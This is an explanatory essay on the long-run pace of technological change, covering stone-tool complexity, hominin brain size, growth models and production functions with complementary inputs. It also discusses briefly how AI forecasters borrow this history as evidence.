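# Why technology stagnates and then accelerates: evidence from stone tools, steam power and long-run growth

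## What it means for progress to stall, speed up or wait on one factor

For most of the past three million years, hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) made tools much as their parents had, and a new way of working stone could take longer to appear than our own species has existed. In the last few centuries, new machines have spread around the world within a lifetime. Archaeologists and economic historians have long tried to explain why technology changed so slowly for so long and then sped up, and people who forecast AI progress now use the same record as evidence. The proposed causes include brains, learning from others, population size, climate, materials, scientific knowledge, fuel and demand.

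A few dates give the outline:

- About 3.3 million years ago, hominins at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya struck large, sharp flakes from stone. These are the oldest stone tools in the record that Key (2026) reviews in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The Oldowan, an industry of simple flakes struck from hand-held cores, follows from about 2.9 million years ago.
- About 1.76 million years ago, toolmakers in East Africa began to shape handaxes by flaking a stone on both faces. Handaxes and cleavers mark the Acheulean industry.
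- About 300,000 years ago, early *Homo sapiens* lived at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Most specialists accept the fossils there as the earliest known of our lineage, according to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco*.
- About 10,000 years ago, people took up farming and settled life, a date that *The Flywheel*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, uses in its history of growth.
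- In 1712, Thomas Newcomen put up his first engine near Dudley Castle in the English Midlands, as Russell recounts in *A New Age*. It was an atmospheric engine: condensing steam left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the air drove the piston.
- Today the world economy doubles in about two decades. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts output in 2019 at twice that of 2000.

The first handaxes appeared some 1.5 million years after the first stone flakes, and *Homo sapiens* appeared nearly 1.5 million years after that. Farming began about 290,000 years later, and Newcomen's engine followed about 10,000 years after farming, in 1712. The time since then is roughly one ten-thousandth of the time since the first flakes.

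The early dates will change, but corrections of the size suggested here would not resolve the puzzle. Archaeologists rarely find the first example of anything, so Key also gives statistical estimates of the true starting points, 3.89 million years ago for flaked stone and 1.82 million for the Acheulean. Moncel and Bae (2026), in *What Is the Acheulean?*, allow a start as early as 1.95 million years ago and count the Acheulean as the longest cultural period known, at more than 1.75 million years.

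### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

A level is the amount of something at a given date. A growth rate is the percentage by which the level rises each year, and a doubling time is how long the level takes to double at that rate. For slow growth, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage, so something growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, and something growing at 0.03 percent a year doubles in about 2,300.

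Technology improved slowly before the Industrial Revolution, and people who say that nothing happened are confusing its level with its rate of growth. To correct this, the economic historian DeLong's *The False Calm Before Steam* uses a rough index of the world's technology, calculated by multiplying average income by the square root of population. With 1870 set at 1.0, the index was 0.081 in 3000 BCE, 0.147 in 1000 BCE and 27.1 in 2024. Technology therefore rose by about 80 percent between 3000 and 1000 BCE, but at 0.03 percent a year, no one alive could have noticed. Income per person barely shows the rise because the economy was Malthusian, meaning that population growth absorbed gains in output and kept most people near subsistence.

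DeLong calls the index very crude and does not insist on the square root. It still distinguishes between two things that people call stagnation, a level that does not change and growth too slow to notice. Acceleration means that the growth rate rises. The growth rate has not risen steadily. By DeLong's figures, it fell from 0.060 percent a year in the period before 150 CE to 0.007 percent over the next six and a half centuries.

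Three simple patterns of growth, each starting from a level of 1, show how much the shape matters:

| Year | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: adds 1 every 25 years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Exponential: doubles every 25 years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| Hyperbolic: 100 / (100 − year) | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

Under constant growth, the level rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. Under exponential growth, the percentage rate stays fixed. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level, and in this example successive doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. The hyperbolic series stays below the exponential one for more than 90 years, then overtakes it and grows without limit as year 100 approaches.

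One equation describes both of the faster patterns. In a comment on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman writes the growth rate as s × y^B, where y is the level, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the level feeds back into growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, as in the bottom row of the table, where s is 0.01. For any B above zero, y reaches infinity at a finite date.

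Economic growth must have sped up over time, because today's rate implies impossibly low incomes in the past. The Roots of Progress quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown at 2 percent a year for the previous thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. A second essay from the same organization, *Why was progress so slow in the past?*, shows the acceleration on a chart of world output. Growth at a constant rate would be a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but the output line curves upward.

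The kind of acceleration is harder to determine. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic-type model, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model fits the series well, but it projects infinite output around 2047, which Roodman regards as impossible. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar projection, that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and population growth peaked in 1968. Using only earlier data, Roodman's model also predicts too little growth for the 19th century and too much for the decades since 1990.

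*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few growth modes, long periods that each have a roughly constant doubling time. Hanson's preferred fit has doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. In this fit, the world economy is still partway into the industrial mode, so it doubles more slowly than every 6.3 years. The average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, though the fit with modes also has more adjustable parameters.

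If growth was hyperbolic all along, the feedback from size to growth could have produced the Industrial Revolution without any new ingredient around 1700, whereas if history moved in modes, each change of mode needs its own explanation. The data may be too weak to show which is right. Much of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is about how well anyone can estimate historical growth rates, and Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is just 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

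### When one input sets the pace

An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses this example to ask what would limit progress in a world with very capable AI. Planes are the rate-limiting factor here, the input whose scarcity limits how fast progress can be made. Planes and pilots are also complements, because more of one makes the other more productive.

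Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one with two inputs, X and Z, is

output = [0.5X^r + 0.5Z^r]^(1/r)

The number r sets how well one input can stand in for the other. With r = −1, the formula becomes 1 divided by (0.5/X + 0.5/Z), which is easy to work by hand:

- With X = 1 and Z = 1, output is 1.
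- Raise X to 100 and leave Z at 1. The sum in the brackets is 0.005 + 0.5, and output is 1.98. Even an unlimited supply of X would bring it only to 2.
- Now double Z to 2. The sum is 0.005 + 0.25, and output jumps to 3.92.
- Had Z doubled while X was still 1, output would have reached only 1.33.

The same doubling of Z adds 98 percent in one case and 33 percent in the other. The difference is due to latent capacity, a resource or ability that yields little until its missing complement is available. Someone watching only output would have seen almost no change while X grew a hundredfold, then a sudden leap when Z doubled, and would probably have attributed the whole leap to Z.

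Latent capacity in this sense depends on r:

| r | Output at X = 100, Z = 1 | Gain from doubling Z there | Gain from doubling Z at X = 1, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | 50% |
| close to 0 | 10 | 41% | 41% |
| −1 | 1.98 | 98% | 33% |
| minus infinity (fixed proportions) | 1 | 100% | 0% |

A stock of X gives a later increase in Z a larger percentage effect only when r is below zero. If the inputs substitute for each other easily, a society with plenty of X relies on X instead of Z.

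Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), so an r of −1 is an elasticity of 0.5. That is not extreme, since Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labor. Their model treats production as a chain of tasks with an elasticity below one, so the scarcest task limits output even if every other task is free. They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had handed no new tasks to machines after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers can do almost instantly, though a person still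 has to decide which matrix to invert.

Measuring r is difficult even with modern accounts. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied spending at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and estimated an elasticity of 2.58 between researchers and computing power, which makes them substitutes. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to about zero, which makes researchers and experiments close to perfect complements. No one has data of that quality for the Stone Age, so there the formula helps us reason about what a missing ingredient would do, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

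The missing ingredient can be an insight rather than a material thing. Amodei points out that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Several ingredients can also be missing at once. The Roots of Progress lists what a would-be inventor of a threshing machine lacked in the 1300s, from precision metal parts to investors and a postal service, but leaves open which of these were fundamental and which followed from the others.

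### Four tests for a proposed cause

Almost any factor that grew over the long run will look like a cause of progress on a chart. Four questions help to narrow the field:

1. Timing: did the factor change just before the acceleration?
2. Comparison: did places with more of it advance faster?
3. Stagnation: were there societies that had it and still stood still?
4. Removal: does taking it away reverse progress?

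The electronic computer does well on the timing test. The Roots of Progress essay *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"* notes that people badly wanted fast calculation, that earlier electromechanical machines worked but were slow, and that vacuum tubes made the ENIAC of 1945 hundreds to thousands of times faster. The tube amplifier dates from 1907, so "just before" can mean decades before. According to the essay, delays should be longer in poorer and less educated societies. For stone tools, "just before" may have to mean 100,000 years or more, because the dates are no more precise than that.

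It can also be unclear which of two changes came first. Key describes a hand bone from 1.42 million years ago with a small projection that steadies the hand under heavy loads. Key leaves open whether this feature made handaxes possible or whether generations of handaxe use favored people who had it.

Comparing places has a similar weakness, since a place may have more people or more schools because its technology was already better. The comparison works best when the places differ in little besides the factor being studied.

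If a society had a factor and still stagnated, that factor was not enough by itself. At Namorotukunan in Kenya, hominins were making Oldowan tools 2.75 million years ago and again 2.44 million years ago. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* reports that they had a keen sense of how different rocks break. Neither that skill nor a changing environment took them beyond the Oldowan in 300,000 years. Skill with stone may still have mattered to what came later. In the worked example, a society with X = 100 and Z = 1 is stuck at 1.98, but it needs that X of 100 to leap to 3.92.

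Reducing each input in turn shows which one is scarce now. For example, if X = 100 and Z = 2, halving Z cuts output by about half, while halving X cuts it by 2 percent. If progress does not reverse when an input is removed, that is weaker evidence about which input was scarce, because people can keep using an invention after the conditions that produced it have gone.

A rate-limiting factor should do well on the tests of timing, comparison and removal. Latent capacity, by contrast, is present long before the acceleration, and many societies have it but make little progress.

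### The four factors that AI writers borrow

Writers who use human history to think about AI tend to match four candidate factors with parts of AI development. Brain size stands for computing power. The brain's way of learning stands for algorithms, the procedures by which an AI system learns. Accumulated knowledge stands for training data, and population stands for the number of minds at work, whether human researchers or copies of an AI.

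An essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope gives an example of progress that waited on one factor. It appeared both as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad jump in what AI systems can do. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Humans pass some of it on, which is the start of cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up through copying and improvement until no individual could invent it alone. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, brains could already learn quickly, and faster progress waited on a way to pass that learning on.

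Pope's essay uses illustrative guesses for its numbers and argues against applying the human pattern to AI. AI developers already use most of their computing power for learning, so Pope sees no comparable reserve to draw on.

The pairing of human and AI factors is an analogy, and each part of it needs testing. The size of an AI model and the number of copies running both depend on the same supply of chips, and in Whitfill and Wu's model better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the hardware it has. By contrast, brain size and population are much more loosely linked in humans, since a population can grow a thousandfold while brains stay the same size.

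## What stone tools show about 3.3 million years of slow change

Stone tools are the only evidence of technology that covers the whole 3.3 million years. Wood, hide and fiber usually rot, so most of what archaeologists know about the pace of early technology comes from chipped stone. To say that toolmaking became more complex, they need a way to compare tools, and the easiest is to look at how people make them.

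### Making a flake, a handaxe and a Levallois flake

The simplest product of knapping, the chipping of stone into tools, is a flake:

1. Choose a fine-grained cobble as the core and a tough, rounded stone as the hammer.
2. Hold the core in one hand and find an edge where two surfaces meet at less than a right angle.
3. Strike just in from that edge. A crack runs through the stone and a thin, sharp flake comes off.
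4. Turn the core to another suitable edge and strike again.

Each good blow yields a tool. A handaxe takes longer because the knapper is shaping the piece that stays in the hand:

1. Start with a flat cobble, or strike a flake more than 10 centimeters long from a large block.
2. Strike smaller flakes inward from the edge, across one face.
3. Turn the piece over and strike the hollows that those flakes left, so that new flakes come off the other face.
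4. Alternate until the two faces meet in a sharp edge that runs around to a tip.
5. For a thin handaxe of the later kind, chip or grind the edge to strengthen it before a blow, then use a softer hammer of wood or antler to take off long, thin flakes.

A bad blow can snap the piece or leave a lump that no later blow will remove, so the knapper has to think ahead. Planning matters even more in the Levallois method, which takes its name from a suburb of Paris:

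1. Strike flakes from around the edge of a core, so that the edge can take further blows.
2. From that edge, strike flakes across the upper face until it is gently domed, like a tortoise's shell.
3. Chip a small platform at one end for the final blow.
4. Strike the platform. One broad flake comes off, and the shape of the dome has largely fixed its size and outline in advance.

Most blows in this method only prepare for a later one. The final flake could serve as a scraper, knife or spear tip, according to Courthouse News (2024).

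*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures this kind of complexity by counting the levels of goals nested inside one another. Striking an Oldowan flake involves four levels, and striking a late Acheulean flake involves six, because preparing the platform is a subtask with its own parts. Stout and colleagues at Emory University (2021) looked for sequences of actions that recur during toolmaking and compressed each sequence into a single rule. By this and other measures, making a handaxe was about twice as complex as making a flake.

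A more complex method is not harder in every respect. In *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills*, Muller, Shipton and Clarkson (2022) timed and measured one expert knapper's work with four methods. The knapper made handaxes, Levallois flakes, discoids (cores flaked around the rim) and prismatic cores (which yield long, narrow blades).

| Method | Median time per strike | Median platform area | Median flake, as share of all flake mass from the core | Hammer changes per minute |
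|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoid | 0.60 s | 160 mm² | 0.67% | 0.16 |
| Handaxe | 0.60 s | 38 mm² | 0.39% | 0.09 |
| Levallois | 0.53 s | 80 mm² | 0.24% | 0.83 |
| Prismatic blade | 0.77 s | 39 mm² | 0.36% | 0.50 |

The platform is the part of the struck surface that comes away with the flake. A small platform means the blow landed close to the edge, where there is little room for error. Handaxes therefore needed more precise blows than Levallois cores, while the Levallois method involved removing smaller flakes and switching between hammers far more often. The figures come from only one knapper, who was modern, so we cannot use them to determine which method *Homo erectus* would have found hardest.

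### When each method appears

The dates below, and the statistical estimates beside them, come from Key.

| Technology | Earliest good evidence | Estimated start |
|---|---|---|
| Flaked stone at Lomekwi 3, Kenya | 3.3 million years ago | 3.89 million |
| Oldowan | 2.9 million | 3.15 to 3.44 million |
| Acheulean | 1.76 million | 1.82 million |
| Victoria West cores, which knappers prepared to yield large standard flakes | about 900,000 | – |
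| Levallois-like cores for making handaxes and cleavers | 400,000 | – |
| Levallois flaking in South Africa and Kenya | 320,000 to 280,000 | – |

The estimate for the Oldowan overlaps with the date of Lomekwi 3, so the two may belong to a single tradition. Key warns that these estimates are more precise than the dates that go into them. The intervals do shrink, from about 1.1 million years between the first Oldowan site and the first handaxes, to 860,000 years between those handaxes and the Victoria West cores, to about 600,000 years between those cores and Levallois flaking.

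New methods could also stay marginal for a long time. At Jaljulia in Israel, people made handaxes beside a stream at various times between about 500,000 and 200,000 years ago. Rosenberg-Yefet, Agam and colleagues (2025), in *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, sorted 65,174 pieces of flint from five parts of the site. They found prepared cores that they call proto-Levallois, though other specialists doubt the link to Levallois. Only 190 of the pieces, about 0.3 percent, are flakes from prepared cores. Even so, the knappers evidently understood what the method needed, because they chose fine, even-textured flint for these cores and often used coarser flint for handaxes. They made much the same choices in one of the youngest areas as in the oldest.

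### Counting the steps

Names such as "Oldowan" and "Acheulean" are a poor measure of change. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, points out that archaeologists never used a common rule to define these industries, so one name may cover much more variety than another. A tradition can look static partly because its name covers a wide variety of tools.

*Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (Perreault and colleagues, 2013) proposed a common unit of complexity for stone tools: the procedural unit, a distinct step in making a tool. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) counted these steps across the full span of the record.

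*A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) covers 100 archaeological sites. Paige and Perreault worked from published descriptions of the sites and marked each of 33 possible toolmaking steps as present or absent. These steps include using a hard hammer, turning the core, and chipping a platform into shape. A step counts once, however often the knapper repeats it. Of the 145 archaeological entries, 62 follow a single toolmaking sequence, and 83 pool all the steps researchers reported for an assemblage. Ten more entries cover primate tool use and knapping experiments.

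Those last ten matter because a count of steps means little without something to compare it to. Paige and Perreault wanted to know how far toolmakers could get without cumulative culture, and they used three kinds of baseline:

- Apes. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes to fish for termites. Paige counts six steps: fraying the end of a stem, splitting it, separating the fibers, clipping it to length, stripping off leaves and later restoring the brush. Cracking nuts with a hammer and an anvil takes two.
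- Novices. In some experiments, people with no experience of knapping worked out for themselves how to make sharp stones.
- Random flaking. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, a knapper chose at random among the suitable edges of a core, struck off a flake and repeated the process. With no plan beyond the next flake, this still produced pieces that looked like handaxes and prepared cores. The longest sequence had five steps.

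The baselines range from one to six steps. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for the archaeological record, and the examples here use the counts in Paige's thesis.

| Period | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | within the baseline range of 1–6 | simple flaking at Gona, Ethiopia, 2.6 million years ago: 3 |
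| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | early shaped cores at Nyabusosi, Uganda, about 1.8 million years ago: 7 |
| since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | thinned handaxes at Boxgrove, England, about 500,000 years ago: 9 |

The oldest tools did not even fill the first range. They took between two and four steps, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Toolmakers thus took about 1.5 million years to go from two steps to seven, went no higher for roughly another 1.2 million, and then added 11 more in 600,000 years. (Paige's thesis gives 19 steps for a blade technology in Finland about 10,000 years ago, one above the top of the published range.)

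Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, because only after that date are the tools significantly more complex than the baselines. The thesis, an earlier version of the study with 56 sequences, dates the first tools above the baselines to about 1.8 million years ago. Those tools, from Nyabusosi, took one more step to make than chimpanzees use for a termite probe, which isn't enough to show that hominin tools in general were more complex than the baselines by then.

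The apparent speed-up after 600,000 years ago could also be partly an effect of sampling. The thesis has 12 sequences from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from later, and it tracks progress by the longest sequence known up to each date. If one site in 20 preserved an unusually long sequence in every period, the chance of finding at least one would be 46 percent among 12 sites and 90 percent among 44. The longest known sequence would probably grow over time even if toolmakers had not improved.

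Paige tested how much uneven coverage and errors in dating and counting affect the estimate of when accumulation sped up. Using the data as they stood, a statistical model gave a 90 percent probability that the change came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. Paige then allowed for the errors and kept only about three of the later sequences, so that early and late periods had similar coverage. The 90 percent range widened to include almost any date from the present to 3.39 million years ago. Dates in the last million years still fit best, but earlier dates could no longer be ruled out.

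The typical toolmaking sequence also grew longer. The median was five steps before 770,000 years ago and ten between then and the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. Sample size is less likely to explain this increase, because a larger sample tends to raise the maximum but not the median. The evidence that later toolmaking was more complex is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when the pace changed.

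The median has weaknesses too. Paige and Perreault note that site reports focus on the most advanced pieces and may omit simple cores. The dataset also has large gaps, including South America, West Africa and most of Asia. Layers can mix the work of many generations, so a reconstructed sequence may combine steps that no single person used together. The count doesn't measure skill or planning, so a poorly made handaxe and a fine one can get the same score.

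Whenever the increase happened, it was not limited to our own species. In the thesis, the sequences of Neanderthals and their close relatives have 9 to 13 steps, and those of *Homo sapiens* before 12,000 years ago have 7 to 15. Paige found no significant difference between the two groups, but had only 6 sequences from the first and 11 from the second.

### Whether hominins ever lost the skill

A technology could look unchanged for a million years because each generation learned it from the one before, or because hominins kept forgetting and reinventing it. If they forgot it for long enough, there should be a period with no tools.

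In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) searched for such a period among 91 dated Oldowan sites in Africa. They found four gaps, of about 90,000, 125,000, 170,000 and 180,000 years. To judge whether any gap was too long to be due to chance in which sites have been found, they used a "surprise test", which compares a gap with the spacing of the five or ten nearest sites on one side of it. The test assumes that one continuous process produced all the sites, then calculates how often that process would leave a gap at least as large relative to that spacing.

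The lowest probability was 0.0699, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so none of the gaps counts as evidence of a loss. The researchers also redrew the dates 5,000 times within their margins of error, and the result held. The sites before and after each gap are in similar regions and have similar tools. Earlier tests had linked Lomekwi 3 to the Oldowan in the same way, so the team infers a continuous record from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

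The test can easily miss a real loss. It turns each gap into a score, S, between 0 and 1, and the probability is (1 − S)^(k − 1), where k is the number of neighboring sites. The score has to exceed 0.28 to be significant with ten neighbors and 0.53 with five, so where sites are few, only a very large gap would count. The test would miss a loss lasting 20,000 years, or a thousand generations, among sites that are often farther apart in time than the error in their dates. One region could also have lost the skill while another kept it.

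Constant reinvention would also leave no gap in the tool record, as Key and colleagues acknowledge. Their result shows that whatever process produced Oldowan tools was always at work. They favor learning from others as the explanation because of evidence from primates and experiments. The test is evidence against one long, continent-wide loss of toolmaking, but it does not show how each generation acquired the skill.

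### Why the tools changed so little

One explanation for the slow change is that early hominins had little ability to accumulate improvements, and the best Oldowan work supports it. Around 2.56 million years ago, knappers at OGS-7 in Ethiopia made tools that researchers group with those of 1.7 to 1.6 million years ago. At Lokalalei 2C in Kenya, about 2.3 million years ago, knappers struck flakes with great control. If later generations had built on such work, more complex tools should have followed soon, but the first handaxes came more than 500,000 years after Lokalalei 2C.

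The missing ability need not have been purely mental, although brains roughly tripled in size over the period. Preparing a platform takes a stronger grip than earlier ways of handling a core, and Key suggests that hominins may not have managed it until they had more modern hands. Paige adds that hominins that grew up fast had less time to learn. Modern people probably need more than a hundred hours of practice, and spoken instruction, to make handaxes like those from Boxgrove. Small or isolated groups could also have lost skills faster than they gained them.

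Another explanation is that hominins copied accurately and already had a design that worked. Key raises the possibility that good teaching and learning kept Oldowan and Acheulean tools stable. Hawks, in *What explains the long stasis of Oldowan sites?*, describes how Namorotukunan went from a well-watered floodplain with many trees to drier, more open country during its 300,000 years of Oldowan toolmaking. The toolmakers may have had no reason to change their tools, since a sharp flake is useful almost anywhere.

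But accurate copying preserves improvements as well as the original design. Over a million years, someone should have found a better method by accident, and good copyists should have kept it. This explanation therefore requires that improvements were very rare or took more effort to learn than they were worth. The second is plausible for the Levallois method at Jaljulia, where people knew how to prepare cores but mostly did not bother.

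Tennie, Premo and colleagues doubt that early hominins copied toolmaking methods at all. They argue that any individual with stones and a reason to break them may have been able to make Oldowan tools. Hominins could have learned from others that sharp stones were useful, as many animals learn what is worth attention, and then worked out how to make them themselves. The tools would have stayed the same because stone always breaks in the same way. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022), which supplied one of the novice experiments behind Paige and Perreault's baselines, supports this view.

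Other experiments appear to support copying, since modern people learn to make even simple flakes much better with a teacher. But early hominins may have made tools without teaching, only less well. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) reviews the injuries toolmaking caused and the time and raw material it took, and finds only a weak case that Oldowan or early Acheulean knappers must have copied one another's methods. The random flaking experiment is also limited as evidence against copying, because the knapper already knew how to strike a core well. It shows that handaxe shapes can arise without a plan, but not that an untaught hominin would have had the necessary control.

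Local differences are a better test of whether toolmakers copied each other. Neighboring groups with the same stone should have made the same tools if each individual reinvented them, whereas copying should have made their methods drift apart in ways the stone does not explain. Paige cites differences among sites at Gona, from about 2.6 million years ago, that copying may explain best, but also notes that evidence for group differences is weak for most of the Oldowan and Acheulean. Both explanations remain possible for the earliest tools.

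Reinvention becomes much less likely as sequences get longer. If a lone toolmaker has an even chance of discovering each step, a method with 3 steps takes about 8 attempts to find, and one with 12 takes about 4,000. The real odds are unknown and the steps are not independent, but few people would expect each generation to rediscover the longest sequences of the last 600,000 years.

### What bone, fire and wood add to the record

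The slowness could also be partly an illusion, if hominins were inventing things in materials that have since rotted. Chimpanzees make termite probes in six steps, but the probes are plant stems and soon disappear. The stones they use to crack nuts, a two-step method, can last. An archaeologist who had only the stones would score chimpanzees at two steps instead of six. Paige and Perreault compare the best that apes do in any material with what hominins did in stone alone, so their comparison probably understates how complex early hominin technology was.

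Finds in other materials fill in some of the long Acheulean stretch. Key's review, from October 2026, gives these dates:

- Hominins were making bone tools systematically by 1.5 million years ago.
- They may have used fire between 1.5 and 1.0 million years ago, and certainly did by 780,000 years ago. There is convincing evidence of cooking by about the same date.
- They made barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago.
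- They made wooden structures, digging sticks and spears by at least 400,000 years ago.

All but the wooden objects are older than the jump in stone-tool complexity 600,000 years ago. A barbed point is a specialized tool, and keeping a fire going takes knowledge that stone tools do not reveal. Judging *Homo erectus* by handaxes alone would miss these advances.

The date of the oldest known wooden tools depends more on preservation than on when such tools were invented. The early spears from Schöningen in Germany and Clacton in England survived because they lay in waterlogged ground with little oxygen. Key thinks it reasonable to infer that spears were in use far earlier, in the Early Pleistocene, because *Homo erectus* already had a shoulder suited to forceful throwing, but calls this reasoning conjectural. Mesoudi, a specialist in cultural evolution, told Scientific American that ropes and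 nets could likewise be more than 600,000 years old and have left no trace.

A broader survey gives some support to the date from stone tools. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) judged what kind of teaching each of 103 cultural traits from the Paleolithic, the long period before farming, would have needed to survive. They conclude that people could explain things to one another openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago. They place a second turning point, toward modern language, between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These conclusions rely on the judgments of modern archaeologists, who did not grow up with these skills, and the survey can include only traits that left evidence.

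Invention was very slow even if most inventions left no trace. Between the first handaxes, 1.76 million years ago, and secure evidence of fire, 780,000 years ago, Key's dates include four inventions: bone tools, Victoria West cores, barbed points and fire itself. That is one every 245,000 years. If nine out of ten inventions were lost, the true rate would be one every 24,500 years, or about 1,200 generations. For the rate to be one every 245 years, 999 out of every 1,000 inventions would have to be missing, and toolmakers would have had to constantly improve what they made from wood, hide and fiber while leaving their stone tools almost unchanged for a million years.

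## Whether bigger or better brains set the pace

Hominin brains roughly tripled in volume while toolmaking went from simple flakes to prepared cores, so brains could plausibly have limited how fast technology advanced. Size is the easiest part of this idea to check, because the cavity inside a fossil skull is close in volume to the brain it held. The volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages 405 milliliters.

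| Hominins | Mean volume and range (ml) | Skulls | Technology of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 (387–550) | 4 | First known flakes, 3.3 million years ago |
| *Homo habilis*, about 2 to 1.5 million | 609 (509–687) | 6 | Oldowan flakes |
| Early African *Homo erectus*, about 1.6 million | 825 (750–900) | 4 | Handaxes, from 1.76 million |
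| Asian *Homo erectus*, about 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 (780–1,225) | 15 | Little change in stone tools until about 600,000 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis*, about 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 (1,165–1,325) | 6 | Longer toolmaking sequences, spears, Levallois flaking |
| Neanderthals, about 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 (1,172–1,740) | 25 | Levallois flaking |
| Ice age *Homo sapiens* | 1,499 (1,285–1,775) | 29 | The longest toolmaking sequences |
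| Living people | 1,330 | over 500 | Farming, then industry |

### Whether tools changed when brains grew

Brains and tools changed together most clearly about 600,000 years ago. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived in the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago), had a brain 50% larger than that of early African *Homo erectus*. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters first appear during its time. Toolmaking also came to involve more steps, although the date of this change is uncertain by hundreds of thousands of years. Handaxes are another fair match, since they appeared at about the same time as *Homo erectus*.

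The first flakes do not fit this pattern. The species that may have made them had brains little larger than a chimpanzee's, and flaking did not soon lead to bigger brains. *Australopithecus garhi*, which lived 2.5 million years ago and may have butchered animals, had a brain of 450 ml.

Brains sometimes grew while tools stayed much the same. In Java, average brain volume rose from 917 ml at Sangiran, more than a million years ago, to 1,148 ml at Ngandong, about 110,000 years ago. East African skulls show no such trend between 2 million and 900,000 years ago. One from Olduvai Gorge, at least 1.2 million years old, held 1,067 ml, while a later one from Olorgesailie held 700 to 800 ml.

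Tattersall and colleagues conclude that most of the increase in brain size came with the arrival of new species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied 285 fossil individuals and found instead that most of it happened within species. They split the age of each fossil into the average age of its species and its distance from that average, to separate change within species from differences between them. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier ones. Once the model allowed for body mass and ancestry, the average age of a species had no significant effect on brain size. Brain size increased slowly in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals.

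The main weakness is the body mass data. The team had no estimate for 184 of the 285 individuals, so they drew one at random for each from the range for its species. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different draws, dates and family trees, and the result also held when they classified disputed fossils differently. If brains did grow steadily, as the team concludes, the match in timing between new tools and brain growth is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any new tool that appeared during that period would coincide with some growth.

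### Large brains without new technology

Neanderthals had brains as large as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time, and Paige found no significant difference between the two species in the number of steps in their toolmaking. Only *Homo sapiens* went on to farm, but Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, roughly 30,000 years before anyone farmed, so they are a poor test of whether a brain that size was enough to develop farming.

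Two early Homo sapiens skulls from Jebel Irhoud, about 300,000 years old, had brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, both above the average for living people. Farming began about 290,000 years later. Much of what a brain of that size made possible went unused for nearly the whole history of the species.

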